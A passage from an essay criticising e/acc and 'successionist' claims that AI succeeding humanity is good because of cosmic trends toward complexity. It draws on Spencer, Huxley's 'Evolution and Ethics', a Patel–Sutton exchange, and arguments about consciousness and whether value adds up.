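Few people would accept that premise if they considered what else it implies. Most species have gone extinct, and if current physics is right, all the stars will eventually burn out. A commenter on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. Even if the doctor is right that her body would feed them, that doesn't justify letting her die.

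Turning free energy into entropy is an especially strange goal. The Sahara reflects about a third of the sunlight that reaches it. Painting it black would turn roughly 700 terawatts more sunlight into heat, more than thirty times the energy civilization uses. If dissipation were the goal, this would be a greater achievement than all of human industry. The e/acc notes also refer to converting energy into "utility", which is a better goal, but then the argument depends on what counts as useful and to whom, which thermodynamics can't determine.

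The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer made a similar argument well before Teilhard or Chaisson. He held that everything from solar systems to societies evolves from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied, and that the most highly evolved conduct is also the best. He also relied on a separate moral premise, that conduct should be judged by whether it makes people happy, and he expected evolution to produce conduct that did.

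The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked this way of thinking in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* at Oxford in 1893. He agreed that evolution could explain our moral feelings, but said it had also produced our cruel and selfish impulses, so it couldn't tell us which to follow. He concluded that society makes ethical progress by "combating" the cosmic process, not imitating it. In an introduction to the lecture published the next year, he compared society to a garden, which survives only as long as the gardener keeps it from growing wild again.

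Huxley argued that people can oppose nature even though they are part of it. He compared ethics to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the engine and keeps it from running too fast. On this view, regulating AI is as much a part of cosmic evolution as building it, so the trend is no reason to prefer one over the other.

Patel raised a similar difficulty when Sutton suggested that we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to future people like them. Being related to our successors, or having made them, wouldn't make them good. Patel thought a reasonable aim was to give AIs something like integrity, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that parents teach their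 children honesty anyway.

### Whether value depends on complexity

A defender of succession can accept all this and still argue that minds, experiences and knowledge are valuable and seem to require complexity. A cloud of hydrogen can't enjoy music or understand its own past. If AI leads to more and richer minds, the next step could be good for the same reason that the appearance of animals and people was.

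This is a serious argument that doesn't commit Hume's error, but it doesn't use the cosmic trend as a reason either. Minds would be just as valuable in a universe that tended to produce fewer of them, and perhaps more worth protecting. Sutton, Jezos and Faggella would also need several further premises to use this argument to support succession.

Those who argue that the next step would be good because it is more complex would have to show that greater complexity brings more of what we value. A mind may need a complex brain, but that doesn't mean anything more complex has a richer mind. The world's financial system, for example, is extremely complex, and hardly anyone believes it feels anything.

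They would also have to show that AI has the valuable qualities, however complex it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that AI might lack consciousness, and that a large number of AIs might behave more like a hive mind than a nation of individuals. It adds that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to study physics, but not necessarily a reason to make art. On consciousness, Jezos and bayeslord reply that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious ones. This assumes that consciousness makes a mind more effective, but nobody knows whether it does. AI models already do much difficult work, and whether they are conscious is still unsettled.

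A further premise is that value can move from one being to another without loss, so that only the total matters. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects this, preferring that our actual descendants spread among the planets, even if they did so more slowly and the total were lower. Many parents likewise wouldn't trade their child for a cleverer or happier one. Agüera y Arcas offers another reason to doubt that value simply adds up. He thinks that running an exact copy of the Earth and everyone on it inside a computer would add nothing of value, because it would only repeat what already exists.

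Someone who does add up value still needs a reason for AI to replace humans instead of living beside them. A shortage of space or energy is unlikely to be one. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could leave us all of it and still collect almost all of the Sun's output. Whether they would depends on their goals, which is a reason to care about who builds them and how.
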